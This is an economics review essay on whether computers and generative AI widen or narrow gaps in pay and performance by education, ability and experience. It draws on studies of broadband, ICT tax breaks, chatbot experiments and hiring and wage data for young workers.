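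Studies that follow the same people as they start or stop using computers have not settled the matter either. Those in France and Britain reached different results, and DiNardo and Pischke suggested that this was because pay gaps had widened in Britain but not in France. Such studies can also understate the effect of computer use on pay, since employers rarely cut the pay of someone who stops using a computer.

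Krueger's evidence about secretaries holds up best. He telephoned temporary employment agencies in four American cities, and 98% of those that answered said that employers would pay more for a secretary with computer skills. The agencies put typical pay at $12.77 an hour for a secretary with these skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical one without them. These are only the opinions of people who place secretaries, but they compare secretaries who differ only in computer skills, which the surveys could not do. They show that employers paid for a particular skill in 1991, but not that computers explain up to half of the growing reward for education. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a paper from the Levy Economics Institute, points out that Krueger's premium would make using a computer worth about as much as two extra years of schooling, which seems unlikely for most users.

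In 2002, Kevin Lang raised a deeper problem with comparing users and non-users. Suppose every architect in a city earns $40 an hour, and new software makes those who use it more productive. Firms that buy it compete for architects until the wage reaches $46, and the other firms have to match that wage to keep their staff. The software has raised architects' pay by 15%, yet users earn no more than non-users. The user premium can therefore be zero even when computers have a large effect on pay, as well as positive when they have none.

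### When broadband reached Norwegian firms

A public programme in Norway came closer to an experiment. The government paid for broadband access points across the country, but because funds were limited, some places got access years before others. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, used these differences in timing to estimate what happened to workers when their firms adopted broadband.

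An invented case shows how the calculation works. Suppose that broadband reaches most of one town in 2002 and most of another in 2006. By 2004, 60% of firms in the first town use it, compared with 20% in the second. Since 2002, graduates' pay has grown by 5% in the first town and 3% in the second, while non-graduates' pay has grown by 2% and 3%. Early access has raised the share of firms with broadband by 40 percentage points, so

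effect of adoption on graduates' pay = (5% − 3%) / 0.40 = 5%,

effect of adoption on non-graduates' pay = (2% − 3%) / 0.40 = −2.5%.

Because the calculation compares whole towns, it is not biased even if the firms that choose broadband are unusual. It assumes that pay would have grown equally in both towns without broadband, and that access affected pay only through the firms that adopted it. The first assumption is easier to believe when the order of construction depends on a public budget than when telephone companies build first in the places with the best prospects.

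Akerman and colleagues found that broadband raised the pay, employment and productivity of college-educated workers and lowered those of less educated workers. Their explanation is that broadband helped graduates with non-routine abstract tasks but replaced less educated workers in routine tasks.

This is the best evidence here that ICT widened the pay gap between education groups. It also shows that a national trend can mislead. Blundell and colleagues found that graduates' relative pay fell in Norway as their numbers grew, so anyone who looked only at the national figures might have concluded that new technology did not favour graduates. For the same reason, the American plateau after 2000 does not prove that the internet favoured neither graduates nor other workers.

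The estimate compares groups by education, so it cannot separate education bias from ability bias. Graduates are more able on average, so they would have gained more than non-graduates even if broadband had helped only people with high ability scores.

### A tax break for small British firms

The British government let small firms claim a generous tax allowance on ICT spending. Gaggl and Wright (2017), in *A Short-Run View of What Computers Do*, compared firms just small enough to qualify with firms just too large. Firms just either side of the limit should be nearly alike except for the allowance, so a sudden difference in pay or hours at the limit is probably due to it. Their method also gives a separate estimate for each year, so we can check that the difference appears when the allowance does.

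*A Short-Run View of What Computers Do* covers four kinds of occupation and reports that the extra ICT mainly complemented non-routine cognitive work, such as that of managers and professionals, who gained in both earnings and employment. An earlier version of the paper also reports that ICT replaced routine cognitive work, such as clerical jobs, less than long-run studies had found, had no effect on manual work, and raised output per worker. The weak effect on clerical jobs may reflect the short period, since firms need time to reorganise.

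The results by occupation fit the task view, as Gaggl and Wright conclude. The results also suggest a wider pay gap between education groups, since graduates hold most managerial and professional jobs, but this is less direct than the Norwegian evidence.

Gaggl and Wright's results on the spread of pay within occupations are harder to reconcile with the claim that computers levelled ability. They measured the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of log pay in each of the four occupation groups. ICT spending widened this gap in non-routine cognitive work, where pay should have converged if Ichino and colleagues are right. It had no clear effect in either kind of manual work. In routine cognitive work it narrowed the gap slightly, but the estimate is on the edge of statistical significance.

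The conflict may not be real, because the spread of pay within an occupation does not measure ability. Non-routine cognitive work covers everyone from finance directors to junior technicians. Suppose a firm has two managers who earn $40 and $30 an hour and two technicians who earn $24 and $18, and in each pair the more able worker earns a third more. After the firm buys new software, the managers earn $50 and $42 and the technicians $24 and $20. The reward for ability has fallen from 33% to about 20% in both jobs, but the ratio of the highest pay to the lowest has risen from 2.2 to 2.5, because managers' pay rose more than technicians' pay.

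Hiring could have a similar effect, because a firm that grows after buying computers may take on more junior analysts, which lowers the 10th percentile without changing anyone's pay. Gaggl and Wright also found that the ICT spending led to organisational changes, and that these were associated with more inequality inside the firm. In Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's model, better communication can increase inequality inside the firm even as pay gaps among ordinary workers shrink.

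The divergence of pay within non-routine cognitive work should still make the levelling account somewhat less believable, since convergence would have been easy to cite as support for it. The divergence shows at least that any levelling in these firms, over a few years, was too weak to offset the other ways in which computers widened pay gaps.

### Robots in the operating theatre

Surgeons have similar education, so it explains little of the difference in their results. In *Technology, Skills, and Performance*, Ashtari Tafti studied the hospital records of every patient admitted for a prostate cancer operation in England. In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and steers instruments that filter out hand tremor. As the robots spread, average results improved and the gap between more and less skilled surgeons narrowed.

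The convergence could have had causes other than the robots. Hospitals with robots might also have had better training, and surgeons might have kept the robot for easier patients. Surgeons who look unskilled because of bad luck also tend to improve whatever tools they use. Ashtari Tafti therefore estimated how much surgeons of different skill gained from using the robot, and found that the less skilled gained most. When surgeons used the robot, the differences between them in patient outcomes shrank.

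Unlike the broadband and tax studies, this one measures how well individuals do the job, among people with nearly the same education. It is the clearest case here of a computer-controlled tool that narrowed a gap in skill within one education group. But a robot that steadies surgeons' hands may make up for poor dexterity without making up for poor reasoning. A prostate operation is also a single, well-defined procedure, so the result may not carry over to jobs that combine many tasks. The outcome is patients' health, so the study has no direct bearing on pay.

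### What employers pay for skill with computers

Computers also created a new difference between workers, in how well they use them. Falck, Heimisch-Roecker and Wiederhold (2020), in *Returns to ICT Skills*, measured this with an international survey that tested adults in 2011 and 2012. Participants solved practical problems with a browser, e-mail and spreadsheets. One sample task was to find and bookmark job websites that required neither registration nor a fee. Testing people's skills is a large improvement on asking whether they use a computer, as Krueger's surveys did.

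High scorers might earn more because they are generally able, so Falck and colleagues looked for differences in ICT skill that came from access to the internet. They did this in two ways:

- Across 19 countries, they used the size of the old telephone network, over which the first broadband services ran. Countries with larger networks got broadband sooner, and this mattered most to the young, who grew up with it. Falck and colleagues compared how pay and ICT skill differed between age groups within each country.
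- In western Germany, they used the distance from homes to the main node of the local telephone network. Engineers laid out these networks in the 1960s, when distance made no difference to the quality of a call. Forty years later, homes beyond a certain distance could not get broadband without costly new cables.

By the first method, improving an average American worker's ICT skills to the Japanese average, the highest in the survey, would raise pay by about 8%, about as much as an extra year of schooling. The German estimate is somewhat larger. Both estimates apply to people whose skills depended on whether they could get online, and Falck and colleagues think these people gained more than the average worker would. By a rough calculation, about two thirds of the gain came from moving into jobs with more abstract tasks.

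The Norwegian results suggest a possible flaw in this method. If broadband makes firms more productive, people in well-connected places may earn more for that reason, whatever their skills. Falck and colleagues allowed for direct effects of broadband on productivity within countries and industries, and their results held. They also found that access was unrelated to reading and number skills among people with equal ICT skills, which makes it less likely that their estimates reflect general ability.

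These results are only indirect evidence about the ability gap. ICT scores correlated at 0.78 with literacy and 0.73 with numeracy, so people who do well on general tests usually handle computers better too. If employers began to pay for ICT skill when computers arrived, more able people would have gained a new advantage, which would have worked against any levelling. But Falck and colleagues measured the reward at one date, so they cannot show that it grew. They also isolate the part of ICT skill that comes from practice, and someone of modest ability who grew up with broadband has more of it than someone of the same ability who did not.

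### The missing comparison

None of these studies tracks how pay changes for abler and less able workers with the same education as computers reach their firms. Norway may be the best place to try. Its armed forces, like Sweden's, have long tested young men's cognitive ability, and broadband arrived there in stages, which creates a natural experiment. Without that comparison, the causal evidence remains much stronger for education than for ability.

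| Study | Gap between education groups | Gap between abler and less able people with the same education |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger | Wider, if the computer premium is real | Not tested |
| DiNardo and Pischke | Doubtful that the premium shows an effect | Not tested |
| Akerman and colleagues | Wider | Not tested |
| Gaggl and Wright | Probably wider, judging by occupation | Unclear; pay spread out in non-routine cognitive work |
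| Ashtari Tafti | Not tested | Narrower in surgical results; pay not tested |
| Falck and colleagues | Not tested directly | Possibly wider, if abler people have better ICT skills |

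## Does generative AI narrow gaps in performance by ability and education?

In December 2025, Bigoni and colleagues asked whether AI will widen the gap between education groups and narrow the gap between more and less able people, as they think computers did. They are cautious, partly because the British estimates cover only one country and cannot isolate the effect of computers. Even if those estimates are right, AI may have different effects because it is spreading through schools and workplaces at a different scale and speed, and in different ways.

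The effects of generative AI (models such as ChatGPT that produce text or code on request) are easier to test than those of the personal computer were, because researchers can give it to some people at random and compare their work with everyone else's. These experiments mostly measure how well people do a task rather than what they earn, and they do not all measure the same gap.

### Experience and earlier performance

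Most of the early experiments with generative AI found that weaker workers gained most, according to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed the introduction of an AI assistant among 5,172 customer-support agents. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. New and less skilled agents resolved 30% to 34% more, while the rate for the most experienced agents hardly changed.

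Suppose a new agent resolves two issues an hour and an experienced one resolves three. If the assistant raises the new agent's output by 30% and doesn't change the other's, the experienced agent's lead falls from 50% to 15%. One likely reason new agents gain more is that such a system learns from past conversations how the best agents reply and suggests similar replies to everyone. Katz also concludes in a review of the evidence that AI mostly helps newcomers, who can use it to imitate experienced colleagues.

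An AI assistant can close the gap between new and experienced agents by speeding up learning that would otherwise come with time. It may do little about differences in ability among agents with the same experience.

Two other experiments compared people by how well they had performed before they got AI. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals and let some of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished much faster and the quality of their work rose by 0.45 standard deviations, with larger gains for those who had started out worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group on tasks that AI could do well. The weaker half improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%. If the stronger half had started out 25% ahead, these gains would have cut its lead to 2%.

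All of Noy and Zhang's professionals had degrees, and consultants usually do, so both experiments are about gaps among people with similar education. Those gaps narrowed, and Ichino and colleagues believe computers also narrowed such gaps. Still, earlier performance is only a rough guide to ability, because it also reflects practice, effort and luck.

### The gap that computers widened

People who work for the same firm or in the same occupation tend to have similar schooling, so workplace experiments reveal little about gaps by education. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 across Argentina between September and November 2025. The 520 in the less educated group had finished high school but had completed less than half of any further course. The other 654 had completed more than half of one, and most had finished it.

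Participants each received an e-mail from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance store. They had to work out the cause from a short report with a chart and a table, then write a reply that proposed a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that already had the report. Afterwards, all participants answered questions about the same problem without AI.

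The table shows the results. Scores are in standard deviations, measured from the average of the less educated group without AI.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score, without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Task score, with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Found the cause, without AI | 49.5% | 64.7% | 15.2 points |
| Found the cause, with AI | 84.1% | 88.1% | 4.0 points |
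| Later questions, no AI on the task | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Later questions, AI on the task | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

AI closed three quarters of the gap in task scores between more and less educated people. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the more educated group outscored about 71% of the less educated group when neither group used AI, and about 55% when both did. Less educated people with AI scored far higher than more educated people without it.

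Computers widened this gap, most clearly when Norwegian firms got broadband. If the Argentine result holds in real jobs, generative AI is reversing the effect of computers for which the evidence is strongest.

However, the result depends on the task. Cruces and colleagues designed their task to be hard for less educated people without AI. Matthias Haslberger and colleagues gave other tasks to a representative sample of working-age people in Britain and found no difference in performance by education, even without AI.

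Grading could also have affected the result, because another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, marked the answers. If it was biased towards AI-written text, it would have favoured the less educated group, because 70% of the assistant's users in that group submitted its text unchanged, compared with 60% in the other group. But two economics students marked a tenth of the answers without knowing who had used AI, and their marks had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the model's. A smaller concern is the upper limit on scores. With AI, 21% of the more educated group and 13% of the less educated group scored at or near full marks, so the test may have slightly understated the remaining gap.

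Like the broadband study, the experiment cannot separate education bias from ability bias, because it did not measure ability. The gap between education groups would also have narrowed if the assistant had helped less able people most, whatever their education.

The experiment also does not show that AI narrowed gaps among people with the same education. The published standard errors imply that scores within each education group were about as spread out with AI as without it. This is only weak evidence that ability still mattered as much, because about one in six people given the assistant did not use it, which added a new source of differences in scores.

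### After people lose the assistant

The education gap narrowed much less clearly when people later had to explain the cause of the problem to their boss and answer two multiple-choice questions. Those who had used AI on the task did no worse than the others, and the less educated did slightly better. But the fall in the gap from 0.300 to 0.200 could easily be due to chance. AI helped less educated people produce much better work without clearly helping them catch up in understanding.

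Participants answered these questions within minutes of a single task, so the answers cannot show how relying on AI for months affects people. Studies of students are less encouraging. Bigoni and colleagues cite an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted access to ChatGPT improved high school students' performance on practice exercises but lowered their marks in a later exam without it.

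*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. The tutor lowered final grades by an estimated 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, though this result is only marginally significant, and students participated much less in their courses online. The estimated losses were larger among students whose parents had not been to college. If that finding holds up, AI could widen the gap in what people learn even while narrowing the gap in the work they hand in.

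### Debaters who had to speak for themselves

*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) found that more able students gained more from AI in a debating contest. *Management Science* published it in November 2026, but the experiment took place in March and April 2023 and used ChatGPT 3.5. In it, 142 undergraduates at two Spanish universities debated topics such as rent control one-on-one. After a first round without AI, half received 20 minutes of training and could prepare with ChatGPT, while the rest could use only ordinary internet sources. Three experts who knew nothing about the experiment marked each recording out of 50.

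Among students with a merit scholarship, those with ChatGPT averaged 33.75 points and those without it 30.2, a difference of 11.8%. Among other students, the averages were 30.99 with ChatGPT and 30.52 without it, a difference of 1.5% that could be due to chance. These figures account for first-round scores and other differences between students. Without ChatGPT, scholarship holders did no better than other students by this measure, so ChatGPT seems to have created the gap between the two groups.

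The judges' detailed marks suggest a reason. With ChatGPT, scholarship students used more credible evidence and refuted their opponents better. The other students presented their position more clearly, but their evidence became no more credible. ChatGPT 3.5 sometimes invented facts and references, so students had to decide what to trust.

Only about 9 of the 71 students with ChatGPT and 12 of the 71 without it had scholarships, so an unusually good day for two or three of them could have changed the result a lot. In a more reassuring comparison, which uses the whole sample, only students in the top half after the first round gained from ChatGPT.

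### Chess players who chose when to use AI

Bigoni and colleagues give only one example of AI widening an ability gap, a study of chess. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) followed about 52,000 players on the website Lichess, where anyone can ask an AI to analyse a finished game for free. The AI is Stockfish, a chess engine that finds strong moves, so it is not generative AI. The study measures whether people later play better without its help.

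More skilled players improved more for each game they had analysed. On a scale from 0 to 100, the accuracy of their moves rose by 0.037 points per analysed game, compared with 0.021 for less skilled players. After ten analysed games, the difference in improvement would be 0.16 points, which is tiny given that accuracy typically varies by about 6.5 points from game to game.

The AI may not have caused even this difference. Players usually asked for an analysis after a win, when they had less to learn, and more skilled players were more willing to study their losses. Keen players also practise in other ways. When Riedl and Bogert tried to control for motivation, they found that the analyses did not improve play on average.

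The chess study is therefore poor evidence that AI helps abler people more when everyone uses it, but better evidence about who uses AI well when its use is optional. Experiments that give participants an AI assistant and a tutorial don't capture differences in how well people use AI when the choice is theirs, so they may make AI look more equalising than it is in practice.

### A new gap among students

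Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found that access to ChatGPT neither widened nor narrowed the gap between students with better and worse school results. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except language models. In an exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the others averaged 48%.

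Students with higher grades or more prior knowledge of the subject did not gain noticeably more from ChatGPT than other students. Students gained more if they were more skilled at using AI, meaning they could write clear requests, check the answers and refine them. Beginners with this skill gained the most.

The study had fewer than 180 students, so it could easily have missed a real difference by grades. It is also unclear how AI skill was measured, because Anand and Idan list it among students' self-ratings but later write that they inferred it from behaviour. AI skill had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on a test students took beforehand, so the gap by AI skill may partly reflect the gap in those scores.

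Some beginners with ChatGPT also received a guide to the essential topics and the order in which to study them. They averaged 45% in the exam, compared with 38% for beginners who had ChatGPT alone, and their scores were less spread out. The guide seemed to help beginners with low AI skill the most. Both results are only marginally significant, but they suggest that some students did badly because they did not know what to ask.

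### Knowing how good you are

People also need to judge when AI is more accurate than they are. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 Americans to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. For half of the photographs, some participants also saw an estimate from an AI that was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. Like Stockfish, this AI was not generative.

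Caplin and colleagues measured each person's ability as the share of photographs they judged correctly without help. They also measured calibration, or how well people know their own ability:

calibration = −|average confidence − share of correct answers|.

Someone who is 85% confident on average but right only 60% of the time has a calibration of −0.25. The best possible value is zero.

Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, one person 60% and another 80%. If both people know these rates and rely on the more accurate source, the first accepts the AI's answers and rises to 75%, while the second stays at 80%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5. But if the less able person wrongly believes they are right 85% of the time and ignores the AI, the gap stays at 20 points.

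In the experiment, people with low ability gained most from the AI. At any given level of ability, people who judged their own ability more accurately gained more, and one standard deviation of better calibration increased the gain by about 20%. Less able people were also worse at judging their own ability. Caplin and colleagues calculate that the AI would have reduced inequality in performance nearly twice as much if everyone had judged themselves correctly.

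Experts have this problem too. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists did not make better diagnoses on average with help from an AI that was more accurate than about three quarters of them, because they combined its predictions badly with their own.

### When the answer can be copied

The studies that found narrower gaps differ from the others in whether people could simply hand in what the AI produced.

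| Study | People compared by | AI | Could they hand in its answer? | Gap with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Experience and skill | Customer-support assistant | Yes | Narrower |
| Noy and Zhang | Earlier performance | ChatGPT | Yes | Narrower |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Earlier performance | Generative AI | Yes | Narrower |
| Cruces and colleagues | Education | GPT-4.1 | Yes | Narrower |
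| Caplin and colleagues | Ability at the task | Prediction tool | Yes | Narrower |
| Roldán-Monés | Scholarship, first-round score | ChatGPT 3.5 | No | Wider |
| Riedl and Bogert | Chess rating | Chess engine | No | Wider, perhaps not because of AI |
| Anand and Idan | Grades, prior knowledge | Free ChatGPT | No | No clear change |

Roldán-Monés proposes that even weak performers do about as well as the AI when they can copy its answer, but that they can use only what they have understood and remembered when they have to speak, reply or sit an exam.

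Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser and found no average effect on profits. Entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well gained, and the others lost. Copying the AI therefore cannot fully explain who benefits from it, since all of these entrepreneurs could follow its advice but had to work out which advice was good.

Suppose, for example, that two analysts write reports worth 6 and 8 points out of 10. If an AI always writes reports worth 7, the less able analyst hands in the AI's report and the abler one still writes their own, so the gap falls from 2 points to 1. Now suppose half of the AI's reports are worth 9 and half are worth 3. The less able analyst cannot tell them apart and hands in all of them, averaging 6 as before. The abler analyst keeps the good ones and rewrites the bad ones, averaging 8.5, so the gap grows to 2.5 points.

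Time may matter too, because checking an answer takes longer than copying it. Bigoni and colleagues expect AI to favour abler people when time is short and to let others catch up when it is not. They propose an experiment that would measure people's cognitive ability, then give them no AI, AI with a tight deadline, or AI with unlimited time. There is little evidence so far. Among scholarship students, those with ChatGPT were much more likely than those without it to feel they had enough time to prepare their debates, but this was not true among other students. In Texas, an extra hour of study a day did not help beginners who were using ChatGPT.

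Studies of programmers are the hardest to reconcile. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found that an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains among less experienced developers. Simone Daniotti and colleagues, using data on more than 160,000 developers, found in 2026 that the gains went mainly to experienced ones. Developers in both studies could copy code, but Cui and colleagues gave out the assistant at random, while developers in the larger study chose whether and how to use AI, as the chess players did.

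### Most of the evidence is about old models

The experiments on ability and education described here used models that much stronger ones have since replaced. The debaters used a model from 2022, and the customer-support study first appeared in April 2023. The newest model was GPT-4.1, which Cruces and colleagues tested in late 2025. As models make fewer mistakes, users have less to check. If the AI in the example always wrote reports worth 9, both analysts would hand them in and the gap would disappear. Scholarship students' advantage in spotting ChatGPT's bad evidence may already be smaller than it was in 2023.

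Better AI will not necessarily narrow every gap, though. Seth Benzell and Kyle Myers showed in a 2026 economic model that AI's effect on inequality can change direction as AI improves, depending on which tasks it can do and whether people who are good at one task are also good at the others. If AI takes over report writing, for example, people compete on the tasks it still cannot do.

None of these experiments gave people an agent, meaning an AI that carries out a whole job by itself. The user of an agent has to decide what it should do, instruct it and judge the result. In Argentina, 22% of the more educated users split their work with the assistant into planned steps, compared with 14% of the less educated. That difference mattered little when the assistant could answer the whole e-mail at once, but it could matter more in a job that takes an agent several hours.

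## Do narrower gaps in performance lead to narrower gaps in pay?

In most experiments where people could hand in the AI's answer, the performance gap between weaker and stronger performers narrowed. Their pay would also converge if employers kept the same staff and paid the same rate for each piece of work. But a tool that changes how much people can do gives firms reason to change whom they hire, what they pay and who does which task.

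### One tool, several outcomes

A hypothetical agency pays its writers $100 for each report. Its ten seniors each finish three reports a day, and its ten juniors each finish two. An AI assistant raises a junior's output to two and a half reports a day but doesn't change a senior's. The table shows how their daily pay could change.

| | Senior | Junior | Senior's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $300 | $200 | 50% |
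| Pay follows output | $300 | $250 | 20% |
| The agency needs fewer juniors | $300 | $250 for eight, nothing for two | 20%, or 50% counting all ten juniors |
| Untrained people can do the job | $180 | $150 | 20% |
| One company controls the AI | $300 | $200 | 50% |
| Seniors move to advising clients | $400 | $250 | 60% |

The agency needs fewer juniors if its clients want only 50 reports a day. The seniors write 30, and eight juniors with AI can write the other 20. Those eight have nearly caught up with the seniors, but the original ten juniors still earn $2,000 a day in total.

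If the assistant also lets untrained people who could earn $150 a day elsewhere write two and a half reports a day, they will take this work until the rate falls to $60 a report. The seniors' lead is smaller than before AI, but everyone who already worked at the agency earns less. Pay falls through the same process in Autor and Thompson's model when a machine takes over the expert part of a job.

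A company with no competitors could charge each junior $50 a day for the assistant, the junior's entire gain from it. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, warns that suppliers could capture gains in a similar way on a larger scale, because many businesses now rent AI from a few suppliers instead of buying their own equipment. Leigh also cites a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth, and most of that return goes to households that already own a lot. Total incomes could then become less equal even as wages become more equal.

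Finally, once juniors can handle most of the reports, the agency may move its seniors to work that pays better. The smaller gap in report writing would then not narrow the gap in pay, because the seniors would no longer be writing reports.

### What the experiments hold fixed

In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger accepts the experimental results but argues that they are weak evidence about inequality, because everyone in an experiment does the same task. At a law firm, by contrast, a new associate drafts memos while a partner looks after clients and plans legal strategy. If both had to write a memo, AI would help the associate more. But if AI is better at drafting memos than at looking after clients, it may threaten the associate's job. AI could also raise productivity in well-paid office work and do little for low-paid service work, which would widen the pay gap between occupations.

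Experiments also give AI to people who already have the task, so they cannot show a firm deciding not to advertise a job because AI can do the work. This is Lichtinger's most important criticism, since it applies even to large, well-designed experiments. But Lichtinger also sees a reason for optimism in the possibility that AI will let more people into well-paid occupations, which the experiments also miss.

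The paper behind this argument, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, treats pay in each occupation as a race between higher productivity and easier entry. In a simple version, if σ is the elasticity of demand for an occupation's work and pay elsewhere does not change,

change in log pay = (1 − 1/σ) × productivity gain − (1/σ) × growth in the number of workers.

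When σ is 2, a productivity gain of 20 log points raises pay by 5 log points if the number of workers grows by 10 log points, and lowers it by 5 if the number grows by 30.

To measure both effects, Hosseini and Lichtinger had language models rate how much expertise 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations require with and without AI. They estimated that AI saves more time in occupations that require more expertise. They also estimated that it lets more people qualify for those occupations, except at the very top, where hardly anyone is close to qualifying.

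In the model, pay rises sharply in the most expert occupations. In upper-middle occupations, new entrants cancel much of the pay gain from higher productivity. Pay also rises somewhat in low-wage occupations, because some workers leave for better jobs and those who stay become scarcer. Overall, inequality between occupations grows. In a separate version that allows for the time people need to retrain, easier entry alone reduces inequality by about 9% in the long run, and about four fifths of that reduction occurs within nine years.

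The prediction that inequality will grow is much less certain than the mechanism. It depends on estimates from language models of how much easier AI makes each task, which nobody can yet check properly, and the economic model leaves out new tasks and differences in how fast firms adopt AI. The prediction also covers only pay gaps between occupations, not whether a more able accountant will still earn more than a less able one.

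### Fewer jobs for young Americans

The best American data on hiring come from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work language models could do or speed up, and divides them into fifths.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). More experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers already in exposed jobs did not become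 more likely to leave or lose them.

The losses were concentrated in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this with records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less where this kind of automation was one standard deviation more common. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly used AI to help with their own work. We would expect this pattern if firms were responding to AI as the agency does when it needs fewer juniors.

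But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap, and there are good reasons for caution:

- Exposed occupations employ more graduates. In a comparison of the most and least exposed fifths, young people's employment grew by 18 points less in the most exposed, but by only 9 points less after accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation. The smaller figure may understate AI's effect, because AI may hurt graduates precisely by doing what they learned at college.
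- Exposed jobs boomed early in the pandemic. Their relative position has since fallen by about 30 points, of which 13 only reversed the boom.
- From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large national survey, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Remote work is another possible cause, since new staff are harder to train and supervise from a distance and many exposed jobs can be done at home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that accounting for remote work changed their estimates little. But Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that advertisements for junior jobs in exposed occupations fell more than those for senior jobs, and that the two began to diverge in 2021–22, before ChatGPT. Remote work accounted for the difference that a simple before-and-after comparison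 would attribute to AI.

The case that AI has had an effect may be stronger in software, where language models can do many of the tasks that firms used to give beginners. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) estimate that after ChatGPT's release, vacancies for junior developers fell by 14% to 15% relative to those for senior developers.

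### Did the firms that adopted AI cut back?

If AI caused junior hiring to fall, hiring should have fallen most at firms that use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tested this with the résumés of 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for staff to build generative AI into its work. After firms adopted AI, their junior employment fell sharply compared with that at other firms, while their senior employment hardly changed.

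Danish data lead to a different conclusion. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how chatbot users and non-users had fared since ChatGPT's release. Employment of young people in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not.

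The two studies may disagree because they count different firms as adopters. An American firm that hires specialists to install AI has probably changed more than a Danish one that encourages its staff to use a chatbot. The firms that hire such specialists may also have been planning to employ fewer juniors anyway. The Danish records end in December 2024, so they cannot show the effects of more recent AI.

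Chatbots did not noticeably change Danish workers' earnings or hours either. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out average effects larger than 2%, and they found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day. In *Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated that chatbots saved users only 3% of their time on average, so pay would have changed little even if employers had passed on the full value of the time saved.

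Some Danish workers seem to have used chatbots to get into better jobs. Chatbot users were more likely than others to change occupation, often moving into IT support or office work, which do not require formal qualifications. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. This fits the idea that AI makes occupations easier to enter, but people who change occupation usually do so because they have found better pay, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to chatbots.

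Swedish employers responded more like American ones. According to ProMarket, an online magazine, the employers most exposed to AI hired fewer people aged 22 to 25, while departures changed only about a quarter as much as hiring did. Swedish rules generally require employers to dismiss their newest staff first, but firms can easily shrink by hiring fewer people instead.

The Australian government report *AI and employment in Australia* (DEWR, 2026) found that employment grew by 5.6% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 9.5% in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and February 2026. Many of the exposed jobs are clerical and were already in decline. After allowing for earlier trends, employment was about 2% lower in an occupation whose exposure was one standard deviation above average. That estimate is no longer statistically significant under either of two other measures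 of exposure. Employment of Australians aged 20 to 24 grew slightly faster than that of older people, so there is little sign of the American pattern.

### Lower pay for juniors

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) reports the largest estimated effects on pay. It compares occupations at the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure to generative AI in American industries such as finance, information and professional services. In official data, median hourly pay in the more exposed occupations had fallen by 4.9% relative to the less exposed ones by 2025. By mid-2026, the relative fall was 8.7% in advertised pay and 10.8% in estimated starting pay. There was no detectable change in employment.

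The fall was about 7.5% in junior positions and 3.2% in mid-level ones, with no clear fall in senior positions. Pay in exposed occupations therefore fell relative to pay in other occupations, and the pay gap between junior and senior staff within them grew. If AI caused both changes, it widened the seniority gap, whereas the customer-support experiment might lead us to expect a narrower one.

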